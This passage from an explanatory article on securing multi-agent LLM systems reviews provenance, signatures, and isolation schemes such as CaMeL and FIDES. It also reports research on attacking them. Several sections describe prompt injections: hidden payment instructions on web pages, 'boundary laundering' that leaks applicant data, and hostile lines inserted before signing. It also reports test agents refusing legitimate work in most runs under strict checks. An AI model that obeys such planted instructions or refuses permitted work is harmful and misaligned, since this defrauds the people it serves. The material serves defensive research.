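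NIST accepted comments until 2 April. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports that NIST received more than 600 formal responses and plans a project to demonstrate how agent identification could work. According to NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the agency has since released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback continuously. This work is still some way from a finished standard, and it focuses on agents inside organisations, where the employer can act as the central authority. Sybil identities are easiest to create where there is no employer, as in the example marketplace.

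### The privacy objection

If every agent must act under its principal's verified name, others can find out what that principal is doing. A rival could learn that the firm is about to furnish a new office. An employee who uses an agent to ask about whistleblower protection, or a patient who uses one to ask about a disease, has much more to lose. Kamvar and colleagues made anonymity one of their five design requirements, and EigenTrust attaches a reputation to a username instead of a real identity.

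A register of principals is also a target for thieves. The Moltbook database exposed the email addresses of more than 17,000 owners, which the site was supposed to keep private. A similar leak from a network that kept passport records would expose more valuable data.

Cryptography can reduce the conflict between privacy and accountability. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes linking each agent to a legal entity through a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Other agents could then confirm that a verified entity was responsible for an agent without learning the entity's name.

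But a proof that some verified entity exists doesn't show that three agents have three different owners. To show that, the network also needs a marker that stays the same each time a principal registers. The marker could be different on every network, so that nobody could follow the principal across networks, but within one network it would still link all of the principal's agents. The organisation that carried out the original check would also know the principal's name, so the system's privacy would depend on that organisation.

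### When the agents share a model

A vote can also fail without an attacker, even when every agent has a different, honest principal. Suppose the five marketplace agents all run on the same language model, which misreads dates written with the day before the month. All five agents would read 03/04 as 4 March and report that a certificate valid until 3 April has lapsed.

Say this happens with 20% of certificates, and on the others each agent is right 87.5% of the time, independently of the rest. Each agent is still right 70% of the time overall, as in the original example, but the majority of five is now right about 79% of the time instead of 84%. Adding more agents can't raise this above 80%, because they all fail together on the certificates with the confusing dates. If their mistakes were independent, the majority of 101 such agents would almost never be wrong.

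To tell the two cases apart, the firm would have to give all the agents the same certificates and compare which ones each agent gets wrong, since every agent scores 70% in both cases when tested separately. If the mistakes coincide, five matching answers deserve little more weight than one. Using different models should help with misread dates, but five different models could still agree on a false answer if they all took it from the overpriced supplier's web page.

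## Checking where a claim came from

To discover that several agents took their answer from the same web page, the coordinating agent needs the *provenance* of each answer, which is the record of where the information came from and who changed it on the way. People expect such a record to answer four questions:

- Who sent this claim?
- Has anyone altered it since?
- What did the sender derive it from?
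- Is it true?

Digital signatures and hash chains can show who sent a claim and whether anyone altered it. A graph of sources can record what the sender derived it from. None of these tools can show that the claim is true. A complete record could trace "the certificate lapsed in March" to a web page as it appeared at a particular minute, and the page could still be wrong. But the firm would know the source of the claim, and a supplier's statement about a competitor's certificate is weak evidence.

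### Signatures, hash chains and source graphs

A *hash function* turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length, called the text's hash. Changing a single character changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

To sign messages, quote agent A needs two matching keys, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it gives to everyone. A's software combines the message with the private key to produce a signature. The receiver's software uses the public key to check that the signature matches the message. The check fails if someone has changed "100 euros" to "130 euros" on the way. A successful check shows that someone with A's private key signed exactly that text.

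A signature protects one message, but it doesn't reveal that someone has deleted another message from a log. A *hash chain* does. Each entry's hash covers the entry's text mₖ and the hash of the entry before it:

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁, mₖ)

When each hash in a log is calculated from an entry and the previous hash, editing or deleting an entry changes every hash from there on. Whoever controls the log could recalculate them all, so someone else has to keep a copy of a recent hash for comparison. Many logs arrange the hashes in a tree instead of a line, so that about 20 hashes are enough to prove that a log of a million entries contains a particular entry.

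A *source graph* records what came from what. Its nodes are documents, messages, tool results and decisions, and its edges are relations between them, such as "this report was derived from that page". *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes influence from support. A false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without being evidence for it. Software can easily record that the coordinating agent read a note, but deciding whether the note supports the agent's conclusion takes judgement. Wang and colleagues call an edge a *candidate link* when the record shows only that content could have passed from a source to a claim. Few of the systems they surveyed have any reported protection against tampering with the record.

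### A signed quote on its way to payment

Suppose the cheaper supplier sends quote agent A a signed offer for the 200 chairs. Every agent that handles the purchase signs its own message, includes the hashes of the messages it relied on, and forwards those messages so the next agent can check them.

| Signer | Message | Includes the hash of |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper supplier | 200 chairs at 100 euros each, fire certificate valid | Nothing earlier |
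| Quote agent A | Offer received at 100 euros, certificate valid | The supplier's offer |
| Coordinating agent | Buy from the cheaper supplier | The reports from A, B and C |
| Compliance agent | Purchase approved | The coordinating agent's choice |

Before paying, the payment agent's software checks all four signatures, follows the hashes back to the supplier's offer and compares the prices.

Signing every hop limits what a compromised hub can do. In a star network without signatures, a compromised coordinating agent could tell the compliance agent that A had found nothing below 140 euros. With signatures, it would need a report saying so signed by A. It could still withhold A's report, and the compliance agent would notice only if it expected one from each quote agent. Quote agent C could also still leave out the offer that earns its broker no commission, because the signatures on its other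 three offers don't show that a fourth exists.

An old message can also cause trouble, since last year's offer still has a valid signature. Each message therefore needs the purchase request number and an expiry date.

If the supplier lied about its certificate, every check succeeds and the firm buys uncertified chairs. The compliance agent can reduce that risk by getting a signed statement from the certificate's issuer. The issuer could also be wrong, but it is in a better position to know and has less reason to lie.

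### Valid signatures on wrong claims

An attacker who steals A's private key can sign anything as A. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026), a proposal for messages that carry their own evidence, advises receivers who learn of a leaked key to remove it and treat anything they have accepted since the leak as unverified. The thief can backdate messages, so dates alone don't show which ones are safe. A hash chain helps if another party kept a copy of the latest hash from before the theft, because the thief then can't insert a message into the log before that point.

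The signer may also be honest but deceived. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this with invented office requests, such as granting access or approving payments. A coordinating agent listed the user's requirements, two workers made proposals, and another agent merged them into a decision. For each requirement, the coordinating agent copied the exact words from the request and added a rule that a program could check. Ordinary code signed the list and later checked the final decision against it.

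Signing worked well against tampering in transit. When an intermediary altered a requirement, systems running on the small model Qwen3-8B made a decision that violated the original request in 79.2% of runs with an unsigned list of requirements and in none with a signed one. The signed system mostly achieved this by refusing to act in 97.9% of runs, so an attacker who only wanted to stop the purchase would have succeeded.

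One hostile line added before the signing was much more effective. It raised the share of runs that ended in a violation from 14.6% to 37.5% with Qwen3-8B, from 11.1% to 63.9% with gpt-oss-20b and from 16.7% to 97.2% with gemma-4-12b. In all of these violations, the list was already wrong when the code signed it. Chen and colleagues then designed a check on the list before signing, which blocked all these violations. But they derived the check's word lists from the same fixed attack templates, and it rejected between 11% and 46% of honest requests, depending on the model. Larger models might resist the hostile line better, but if they produced a wrong list, its signature would still be valid.

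A summary can omit the source of a claim even when there is no attacker. If the coordinating agent signs the sentence "only one supplier qualifies", the signature protects the conclusion, but the reasons for it are missing. Chen and colleagues had a language model shorten each handoff to at most 120 words. With ordinary text, the share of runs with a violation rose from 62.5% to 75.0%. With signed lists, it stayed at 14.6%, though the systems using them also refused to act in about 40% of runs.

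The firm could require every claim in a summary to include an exact quotation and the hash of the source, and use code to check that the quotation appears in the source. This would catch invented quotations but not misleading ones. If the issuer's page showed that the certificate lapsed in March and that the issuer renewed it in April, an agent could quote only the part about the lapse.

Source records are most useful when two agents appear to confirm each other. If quote agents A and B both report that the certificate has lapsed and include the hash of the same page, the coordinating agent should count their reports as one piece of evidence.

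Matching hashes reveal only identical copies. The overpriced supplier could publish its claim on two websites in different words, or two honest journalists could rewrite the same press release. In either case, the source graph would end at two unlinked pages, because the copying happened before any agent in the network began keeping records.

### What happened when routers started checking

Engineers have been testing some of these ideas in internet routing since long before networks of language models existed. The internet consists of many separate networks, whose routers announce to their neighbours which addresses they can reach, and the neighbours pass the announcements on. Routers are therefore automated agents that act on each other's claims, and for a long time most did so with little checking.

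In February 2008, the government of Pakistan ordered the country's internet providers to block YouTube. According to *A Pakistani ISP "Hijacks" Youtube* (2008), written on 24 February, Pakistan Telecom set up its own machines with YouTube's addresses instead of filtering out traffic to the site. At 18:47 UTC that day, it announced a block of 256 addresses that included those addresses. YouTube was announcing a larger block of 1,024, but routers prefer the more specific route, which was Pakistan Telecom's.

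Pakistan Telecom's provider, PCCW Global, passed the announcement on to the rest of the internet without validating it, according to CircleID. RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking* shows that the false route reached its greatest extent within two minutes. YouTube responded after 80 minutes by announcing the same block of 256 addresses, and then announced each half separately, which made its routes more specific than the false one. PCCW withdrew the false route at 21:01. Pakistan Telecom was probably careless rather than malicious, since it wanted to block YouTube only in Pakistan, and the networks that spread its claim were honest.

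Two years earlier, engineers had started work on the *Resource Public Key Infrastructure* (RPKI), a system that can stop such announcements. The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record naming the networks allowed to announce it. In *origin validation*, other networks compare announcements with these records and can reject those that don't match. If YouTube had been able to publish such a record and PCCW had checked it, PCCW could have rejected the false route.

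Origin validation proves only that the holder of the addresses authorised the network at the start of the route. An announcement also lists its *path*, the networks it has supposedly passed through. The path is a provenance record, but origin validation doesn't check it, so an attacker can invent a path that starts at the authorised network. *Enforcing the First AS in BGP AS_PATHs*, by Herdes, Walters and Zhang, describes hijacks from 2026 with forged paths. One path included their employer, Cloudflare, next to a network that Cloudflare has no connection with.

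A newer kind of signed record lists a network's legitimate providers, which makes many forged paths detectable. But Herdes and colleagues point out that an attacker can evade this check by including a legitimate provider in the false path. They recommend also checking that the most recent network on the path is the neighbour that sent the announcement. According to APNIC (2026), the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, only about 0.5% of networks had a published record of providers in February.

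Origin records are far more common. IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* reports that they cover 70% of routes, up from 54% a year earlier. Another count, cited in Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes*, put the share at 67.43% in June 2026. The share of IPv4 addresses (the older type of internet address) in valid routes rose from 53.1% to 65.0% in the year to September, with China accounting for more than half of the rise. A typical route that fails the check is visible from only two of IPinfo's monitoring points, compared with almost 600 for other routes, which is good evidence that rejecting false claims stops them from spreading.

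Getting this far has taken since 2011, when the registries began issuing certificates. Networks have also been slower to check records than to publish them. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) explains that publishing carries little risk, while an operator that starts rejecting routes may accidentally cut off legitimate traffic. A firm that signs its agents' messages faces the same choice, and the signatures do nothing until its software rejects messages that fail the check.

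Checking also gives attackers new opportunities. In January 2024, a hacker logged in to Orange España's registry account with the leaked password "ripeadmin" and changed its records so that many of the company's own routes became invalid. Other networks correctly rejected those routes, which caused an outage at Orange España. Kentik (2025) notes that the outage was possible only because those networks were checking routes.

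A worse case followed in the third quarter of 2026. CNews' *Curator зафиксировал аномальный рост числа глобальных BGP-инцидентов* (2026) relays an account from Curator, a company that sells protection against such attacks. Attackers hijacked part of the traffic of the software company Softaculous with a route that passed origin validation because of how the record for those addresses was configured. Control of the traffic let them obtain a valid security certificate for the company's websites. They used it to send some customers a malicious update, which those customers could not have detected by checking the certificate.

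### Tracing a false claim between language models

A program can compare the fixed fields of a router's announcement with a record, but language models write sentences, so a program must find a claim in the text before tracing it from one agent to the next. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a system that does both while the agents work.

They first measured how small errors turn into a false consensus. They planted an outdated but plausible notice about a data source in one agent's instructions and counted how many agents came to rely on it. In five of six popular agent frameworks, every agent relied on it in every run, even though some teams included a reviewer. In the sixth, 89.2% did. The first agent had good reason to believe a notice in its own instructions, so an error from an ordinary web page might spread less.

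Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct over time. When they moved the correction from the second step to the sixth, the number of rounds affected by the error rose from 1.0 to 3.9. This number was almost bound to rise because it counts the rounds before the correction, but it does show how much work someone would have to revisit.

The defence sits between the agents and intercepts each message. GPT-4o-mini splits the message into single claims, and a smaller model compares each one with a *lineage graph* of earlier claims. The system forwards a claim that follows from confirmed ones. It blocks a claim that contradicts them and returns it to the agent that wrote it, with the conflicting evidence. If a claim neither follows from confirmed claims nor contradicts them, the operator chooses whether the system forwards it with a warning or first checks it against a knowledge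 base.

The tests of the defence covered three frameworks. The attacker inserted a false claim, either stated plainly or disguised as company policy or an urgent security fix. On average, the final output was free of the false claim in 89% to 94% of runs, depending on how much the system verified. When agents reviewed their own messages instead, the figure was 32%. Some individual results were lower than the defence's averages. In LangGraph, a star network, the setting with the least verification kept out only 58% of the claims disguised as policy.

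The graph helped little unless the system acted on it. With blocking switched off, only 3.1% of outputs were clean, about the same as with no defence (2.2%), even though the system still examined every claim.

The method's results also depend on which claims it confirms first. If the purchasing network had confirmed the false report about the certificate first, the compliance agent's correction would have contradicted a confirmed claim, and the system would have sent the correction back. To avoid this, the firm would have needed a knowledge base that already listed valid certificates.

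Another approach is to estimate how credible a source is. In *Combating Knowledge Corruption in Agent Systems*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) propose SecureCollaRAG for agents that retrieve documents an attacker may have poisoned. The agents compare several sources, and a graph neural network (a model that learns from the links between items) gives each document a credibility score that changes over time. The researchers report that the system resists attackers even when the agents hold different kinds of data. The score might expose a page that contradicts many reliable ones, but it would probably help less with a new page about one chair's certificate, because there may be no other page for it to contradict.

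### Can provenance survive rewriting?

The main objection to source records is that language models reword what they read. A model may read ten passages and write a sentence that shares no phrase with any of them, and the sentence won't reliably show which passages influenced it. Asking the model isn't reliable either, since the agent in Check Point's test never mentioned the teammates who had influenced it. Xie and colleagues' system has to infer a claim's source from the wording, so it can miss a paraphrase or link the claim to the wrong source.

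The alternative is to record the inputs outside the model. An ordinary program assembles the model's context, so it can log the hash of every document and message it adds. This record doesn't depend on whether the model reports its sources accurately or how it words its output. In the onboarding trick on Microsoft's platform, the record would have shown that the friendly questionnaire came after an outsider's message.

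But the log lists everything the model read, whether or not the model used it. If each message draws on three earlier ones, a claim can have 81 possible sources after four steps, which is too many to check for a purchase of chairs. The log is more useful for ruling out sources. If the issuer's page isn't among the 81, the agents' confidence about the certificate can't have come from the issuer.

Ghosh's PCM also keeps its records outside the agent, but it logs what the agent did. The agent's tool calls go through a separate signing service whose log the agent can't write to, and the agent never holds a key. An agent that claims to have run a test attaches the log entry. The receiver's software then classifies the claim as proven, unproven or failed, and an agent's own report is never enough to prove it.

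In an experiment with 926 messages, 712 of them lies, PCM accepted ten lies, while checking only the message's signature let through 643. The ten that PCM accepted all involved outdated evidence, such as a test that passed before someone changed the code and failed afterwards. Ghosh designed both the protocol and the lies, so other attackers might find lies that Ghosh didn't think of.

PCM can prove that an agent's tests passed, that it wrote a file, that it reached a website or that a named person approved something. Quote agent A could therefore prove that it had reached the issuer's website, but not that the website listed the certificate as valid.

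Records of this kind are quick to check. Checking a PCM message with one claim takes about a millisecond, though the sender has to wait about a second for the log to update. The message is 7 to 13 times as large as it would be without proof, but still only 4 to 6 kilobytes. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) describes a protocol that separates what agents claim about themselves from what others have attested. A contract with a deadline and a budget, added to each task, makes the message 54% larger and takes a few millionths of a second to process.

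Having language models judge the claims takes much more computation and time. Xie and colleagues' system used between 21,000 and 58,000 tokens for each successful task, compared with about 13,000 when the agents reviewed their own messages, and took up to 218 seconds instead of 92. The purchasing firm could therefore log every input but use language models to check only the claims that decide an order, such as a report that a certificate has lapsed.

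## Keeping untrusted output away from decisions

A log can show that a price came from a stranger's web page, but someone still has to decide what agents may do with it. *Isolation* means designing a system so that untrusted output can't reach certain agents, tools or decisions unchecked. Its three main forms are giving each agent its own permissions and memory, separating the plan from the data it handles, and attaching labels that follow data through the system. Ordinary software enforces the limits in all three, so they hold even when a language model would obey an attacker, but none of them checks whether the price is accurate.

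### Separate permissions and memory

According to *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025), a typical agent can call any of its tools at any time, even while an attacker controls it. The usual remedy is *least privilege*, which means giving each program only the permissions its task requires. In the purchasing network, only the payment agent would be able to move money. If an attacker took over quote agent B and told it to make a transfer, the software would block the transfer.

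Memory can be divided the same way. The quote agents could write to a file of unconfirmed notes that the payment agent can't open, while the firm keeps suppliers' bank details in a register that no quote agent can change. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) describes a system in which one agent keeps the long-term memory and separate agents carry out particular tasks. A filter between them passes on only the data each task needs.

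Limiting tools by role worked well in Paul and Nandy's tests, but quote agent B can still trigger a payment by persuading an agent that has permission to pay. The other two forms of isolation address this problem.

### One model plans and another reads

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed building an assistant from two language models. The *privileged* model receives the user's request, plans the work and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. The *quarantined* model reads untrusted text, such as emails and web pages, but has no tools. An ordinary program called the controller runs both models and passes data between them.

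Suppose the purchasing manager asks for a summary of the latest quote:

1. The privileged model asks for the quote. The controller fetches it, stores it as VAR1, and gives the privileged model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller sends the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to show VAR2 to the manager.

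If the quote contains a hidden instruction to pay, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't pay anyone. The instruction could still corrupt the summary. Willison allowed the quarantined model's output to reach the privileged model only when it is a choice from a fixed list of categories and the controller has checked that it is on the list.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and one programming mistake could leak untrusted text to the privileged model. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another weakness. In their example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in meeting notes. The privileged model plans correctly, but the quarantined model has to extract the address. A hidden line in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead, so the assistant sends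 the document to the attacker. A false bank account number on an invoice could divert a payment in the same way.

### CaMeL

DeepMind researchers designed CaMeL to fix this. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and tracks which values came from which others. Each value carries tags, called *capabilities*, that record its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these tags against a security policy.

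If the program extracts Bob's address from an untrusted email, the interpreter treats the address as untrusted too. It asks the user before sending the message unless the address is already trusted under the user's policy. A purchasing firm could use a similar policy to accept a price from a quote but take a bank account number only from its own register.

A hidden instruction can't add a payment to the program, because the privileged model wrote the program without seeing the instruction. However, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) points out that untrusted data can still affect which of the program's existing branches runs. If the program buys the cheapest chair with a valid certificate, a false report that a certificate has lapsed can change which chair it buys.

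This protection has drawbacks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks that includes prompt injection attacks. Tallam and Miller work for a security company, and they repeat the figure from another source without giving a comparable one for an unprotected agent. They also note that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls. Someone must also write and maintain a policy for every tool, which CaMeL's designers acknowledge is a burden.

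### FIDES and the label rule

CaMeL can't change its plan in response to what the tools return, which is a problem for a request such as "do the tasks on today's list". *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that lets the planning model read untrusted data but limits what it can do afterwards.

FIDES gives each piece of data an *integrity label*, either trusted or untrusted. An output is trusted only if all its inputs are. A summary of nine trusted documents and one untrusted web page is therefore untrusted, even if the page had no effect on it. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), a model's output doesn't reliably show which inputs shaped it, so developers have to assume for now that the output carries the labels of everything the model read.

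A policy then specifies which actions require trusted inputs. For example, it can allow untrusted text in a message but require that the decision to send it and the choice of recipient come from a trusted context. FIDES also has labels for confidentiality. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text that combines the two.

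When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES hides it in a variable, so the planning model's context stays trusted. The planner can pass the variable to a tool without reading it or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. If the planner opens the variable, the planner's context becomes untrusted and the policy blocks consequential actions such as payments.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals. With GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES. When the researchers switched off the policy checks, FIDES still hid the data in variables, but 21 injections succeeded because the planner could open a variable and follow the instructions inside.

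The checks also blocked legitimate work. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed when there was no attack.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack messages | 93% | 20% | 48% |
| Average of the four | 84% | 42% | 50% |

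Many of the banking failures were intended, because the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy was supposed to prevent. FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with policy checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points with a better model, OpenAI's o1.

The perfect security score depended on how the researchers labelled the data. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks targeted it, but a firm can't know in advance which fields attackers will target. In one banking task, the agent changed a password because it saw a suspiciously large transaction. The policy allowed this because transaction amounts counted as trusted. In the purchasing network, an attacker would most want to falsify the amount.

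A 2026 successor, PRUDENTIA, tells the planner about the labels and policies so that it can avoid plans that the checks would block. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested it with OpenAI's o3-mini. Without any human approvals, PRUDENTIA completed 59% of AgentDojo tasks and FIDES 50%. An ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action completed 24%. Kolluri and colleagues argue that this agent is the fairer comparison, because real agents without such defences usually have to ask.

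### A hidden order and a false price

Suppose the supplier of the 130-euro chairs publishes a web page that gives its competitor's price as 135 euros instead of 100. The page also contains a hidden instruction to pay a foreign account immediately. The firm's purchase request is trusted, but the page isn't. If the coordinating agent reads the page, everything it writes afterwards is untrusted, so the policy stops the payment agent from acting on any of it, including the hidden instruction if the coordinating agent passes it on.

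But the same rule would block every honest purchase. The cheaper supplier's real offer of 100 euros also comes from outside the firm, so any decision that uses it is untrusted. To buy anything, the firm has to *endorse* some outside data, which means checking it and then relabelling it as trusted.

The simplest check is a fixed format. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the quarantined model can send the privileged model only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list written in advance, none of which can hold an instruction. The system also limits the length of lists, since a long series of numbers could encode text. In the paper's shopping agent, the quarantined model reads each customer review and returns two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly the review supports the product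 and how relevant it is. The paper reports that no prompt injections succeeded in this or two other case studies. However, a fake review full of praise could still get a score of 10 for supporting the product.

The false price of 135 euros also fits the format. The firm could add further checks:

| Check added to the fixed format | False price of 1,350 euros | False price of 135 euros |
|---|---|---|
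| None | Accepted | Accepted |
| Price must be between 60 and 200 euros | Rejected | Accepted |
| Price must match the competitor's own signed offer | Rejected | Rejected |
| A person must approve the purchase | Probably rejected | Rejected only if the person knows or looks up the real price |

A range check can limit the damage even when it doesn't expose the lie. If the software blocks any price above 120 euros per chair, the firm can overpay by at most 20 euros on each of 200 chairs, or 4,000 euros in total. But the software would also stop the purchase if every supplier's real price rose to 125 euros.

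The competitor's signed offer is the best check here because it comes from a source that the attacker doesn't control.

Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy might accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted source, because this limits the source's influence to one bit of information. The source would find it very hard to pass on a hidden instruction that way, but a false answer can still be expensive. If the question is whether the cheaper supplier's certificate is valid, a false "no" costs the firm 6,000 euros.

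Isolation can therefore stop injected instructions, but not a believable false number in a field that the policy allows. The designers mostly agree. Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading inputs from their threat model because such inputs don't change the agent's task. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can still manipulate the quarantined model, for example with an email that makes it write an empty summary. When they checked which attacks on AgentDojo had succeeded, they didn't count those that only changed text without altering the plan or leaking data.

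Costa and colleagues offer a stricter policy that requires every value in an action to be trusted. It would block the false price, but also every real price from outside that nobody had endorsed. The guarantees of FIDES and PRUDENTIA also depend on the tools being trustworthy. They don't apply if the company that runs the certificate lookup tool is lying.

### Several agents and several owners

CaMeL protects a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether giving it to every agent would protect a whole network. They asked a system of three agents, all running on GPT-5.2, to send Julie a summary of job applications on Slack. One agent queried a database, a coordinating agent summarised the result, and a notification agent sent the summary. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address.

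The database agent and the coordinating agent treated the instruction as data and kept to their plans. But the coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the notification agent, which trusted the whole request and emailed the applicants' data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*, because untrusted data became trusted by passing from one agent to another.

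Their solution, multi-CaMeL, has separate channels for instructions and data. The receiving agent's planner reads the instructions, while values from untrusted sources arrive as variables that it can't read. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Separate CaMeLs stopped nearly all of the benchmark's attacks, but an attacker who knew about the weak boundary could target it. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest for the strongest models. It works only in hierarchies, where each agent receives instructions from a single parent.

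*SafeFlow* (2026) also makes labels follow messages from one agent to the next. A label stays in force until the data meets an explicit rule for release. A language model can point to evidence that the rule applies, but its explanation alone can't remove the label.

Labels are harder to use when agents have different owners. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for such networks, points out that no single owner has authority over all the agents, and that some owners may have different safety policies or a reason to lie. If the broker behind quote agent C labels a price as trusted, the label is only another claim by the broker. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends using fixed formats for everything agents hand over and assuming by default that any sufficiently capable agent, including one's own, could be compromised. The purchasing firm should therefore label everything from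 C as untrusted when it arrives, whatever label C gave it.

### When everything becomes untrusted

The label rule can add restrictions but never remove them. If the coordinating agent reads one web page, all its later messages are untrusted, and so is the output of every agent that reads them. If the agents save their notes in the supplier file, the next order may start with untrusted data too. Security researchers call this buildup of restrictions *label creep*. In the worst case, the firm can't buy anything without asking a person.

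Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated label creep without language models. Their simulated agents carried out tasks of 20 tool calls, some of which introduced a permanent label for sensitive data. The researchers measured the share of tool calls that the label affected, since a policy might block those calls. Integrity labels would spread by the same rule.

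With five tool-using agents and four calls that introduced the label, a complete network had the same share of affected calls as an ideal network designed for each task. The share was about 3 percentage points higher in a ring, about 4 in a hierarchy and about 5 in a star. The hub of a star picks up labels from everything it relays, whereas agents in a complete network can send data straight to the agent that needs it. Adding agents also reduced label creep, but a complete network of 20 agents has 190 links to monitor, compared with 10 in a network of five. Assigning the tools that introduce labels to a few agents helped as well, but no arrangement prevented label creep entirely.

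The simulation may be too pessimistic about star networks. It assumes that an agent takes on the label of any data it relays, but a planner in FIDES or multi-CaMeL can pass on a variable without reading it. The purchasing firm could keep its star network if the coordinating agent relayed quotes in the same way and read only the fields the firm had endorsed.

More precise labels would also help. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests labelling web text by the site it came from, so that a policy could treat the certificate issuer's site differently from a stranger's. Costa and colleagues describe a method that finds which messages influenced an answer, then has the model write the answer again from only those messages. If they were all trusted, the new answer is trusted too. But the guarantee would be weaker if the system ignored untrusted pages that it estimated had little influence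 on the answer.

### When people approve by habit

All these designs refer some decisions to a person. Willison warned in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and the CaMeL paper lists such fatigue among the system's limitations. An employee who has approved 50 harmless purchases probably won't examine the next one closely.

One solution is to ask the user for approval less often. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed an average of 19 approvals on AgentDojo, compared with 37 for FIDES, while completing almost as many tasks (73% versus 76%). It needs fewer approvals partly because it asks the user to endorse data instead of individual actions. If an email lists ten things to do, for example, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But if the user overlooks a malicious item in the email, the agent can carry it out without asking again.

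Tallam and Miller suggest matching the approval to the risk. Their system would let an agent read public data automatically, ask for a quick confirmation before changing the user's own files, and require stronger approval for irreversible actions such as bank transfers. The purchasing firm could ask a person to approve only the final payment. Kolluri and colleagues recommend showing the person where the data came from and whether it is trusted. Showing what the firm paid for its last chairs would also help.

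The evidence that people would make better decisions is weak. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals an agent would have needed, but they didn't test real users. They assumed that people would approve legitimate actions and stop malicious ones. Their results show that people would have to answer fewer approval requests, but not that they would answer them more carefully.

### Does isolation defeat the purpose of several agents?

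Agents that can't read each other's messages lose much of the benefit of working together. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a bug-fixing agent that has to guess what is wrong if it can't read the bug reports because they might contain an injection. Fixed formats solve only part of this problem. *Twin Agent* (2026) points out that the quarantined agent has to compress everything it reads, even though the privileged agent may need only one small detail. For example, a format for prices and delivery dates might have no place to record that one supplier's price includes assembly.

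Developers can reduce this loss by restricting communication only where it leads to a consequential action. The three quote agents could discuss suppliers freely, as long as only endorsed fields reached the agents that choose the supplier and pay. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a system that lets an agent that reads untrusted text also use tools, which the two-model pattern forbids. Labels restrict the agent's tools only after it reads something untrusted, so a quote agent could begin a search with its full set of tools.

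Agents can also divide up work without talking to each other. Willison describes a system that finds this month's invoices among many files by giving each file to a separate agent, which answers only whether that file is relevant. A malicious file can corrupt the answer about itself but not the answers about other files.

But an agent that can only answer yes or no can't explain why a quote looks suspicious. The firm could add a field to the format that lets the agent request that a person read the original quote. An honest agent could use it to flag the 135-euro price, though a hidden instruction on the supplier's page might cause the agent to leave the field blank.

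## Detecting, removing and recovering from bad agents

Isolation limits the damage that quote agent B can do, but B stays in the network and keeps sending false reports. To remove it, the firm first has to work out that B is the problem. The firm can judge agents, messages or traffic patterns, using different evidence for each.

A detector can judge an agent by its record, such as what it said in earlier rounds, how that compares with what the others said, and which tools it called. It can judge a message by comparing the claim with other information, in which case the sender may not matter. It can also judge traffic by who writes to whom, how often and when, sometimes without reading the messages. The relay game on Microsoft's platform would have been easy to spot from traffic, because the same few agents kept passing a request around. B's false report about the certificate would not stand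 out there, since B reports to the coordinating agent on every order.

A bad message can also come from an agent that isn't bad, for example when quote agent A repeats a false claim from a web page.

### Scoring each agent

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector that scores agents based on what they write and which agents write to them. An existing language tool turns each message into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. After each round of discussion, G-Safeguard builds a graph. Each node holds the embeddings of one agent's messages so far, and each link holds the embeddings of messages between two agents. A graph neural network adjusts each agent's numbers using those of the agents that write to it, so the agent's final score also reflects its neighbours. If the score is high enough, the system cuts the agent's outgoing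 links for the next round, but the agent can still receive messages.

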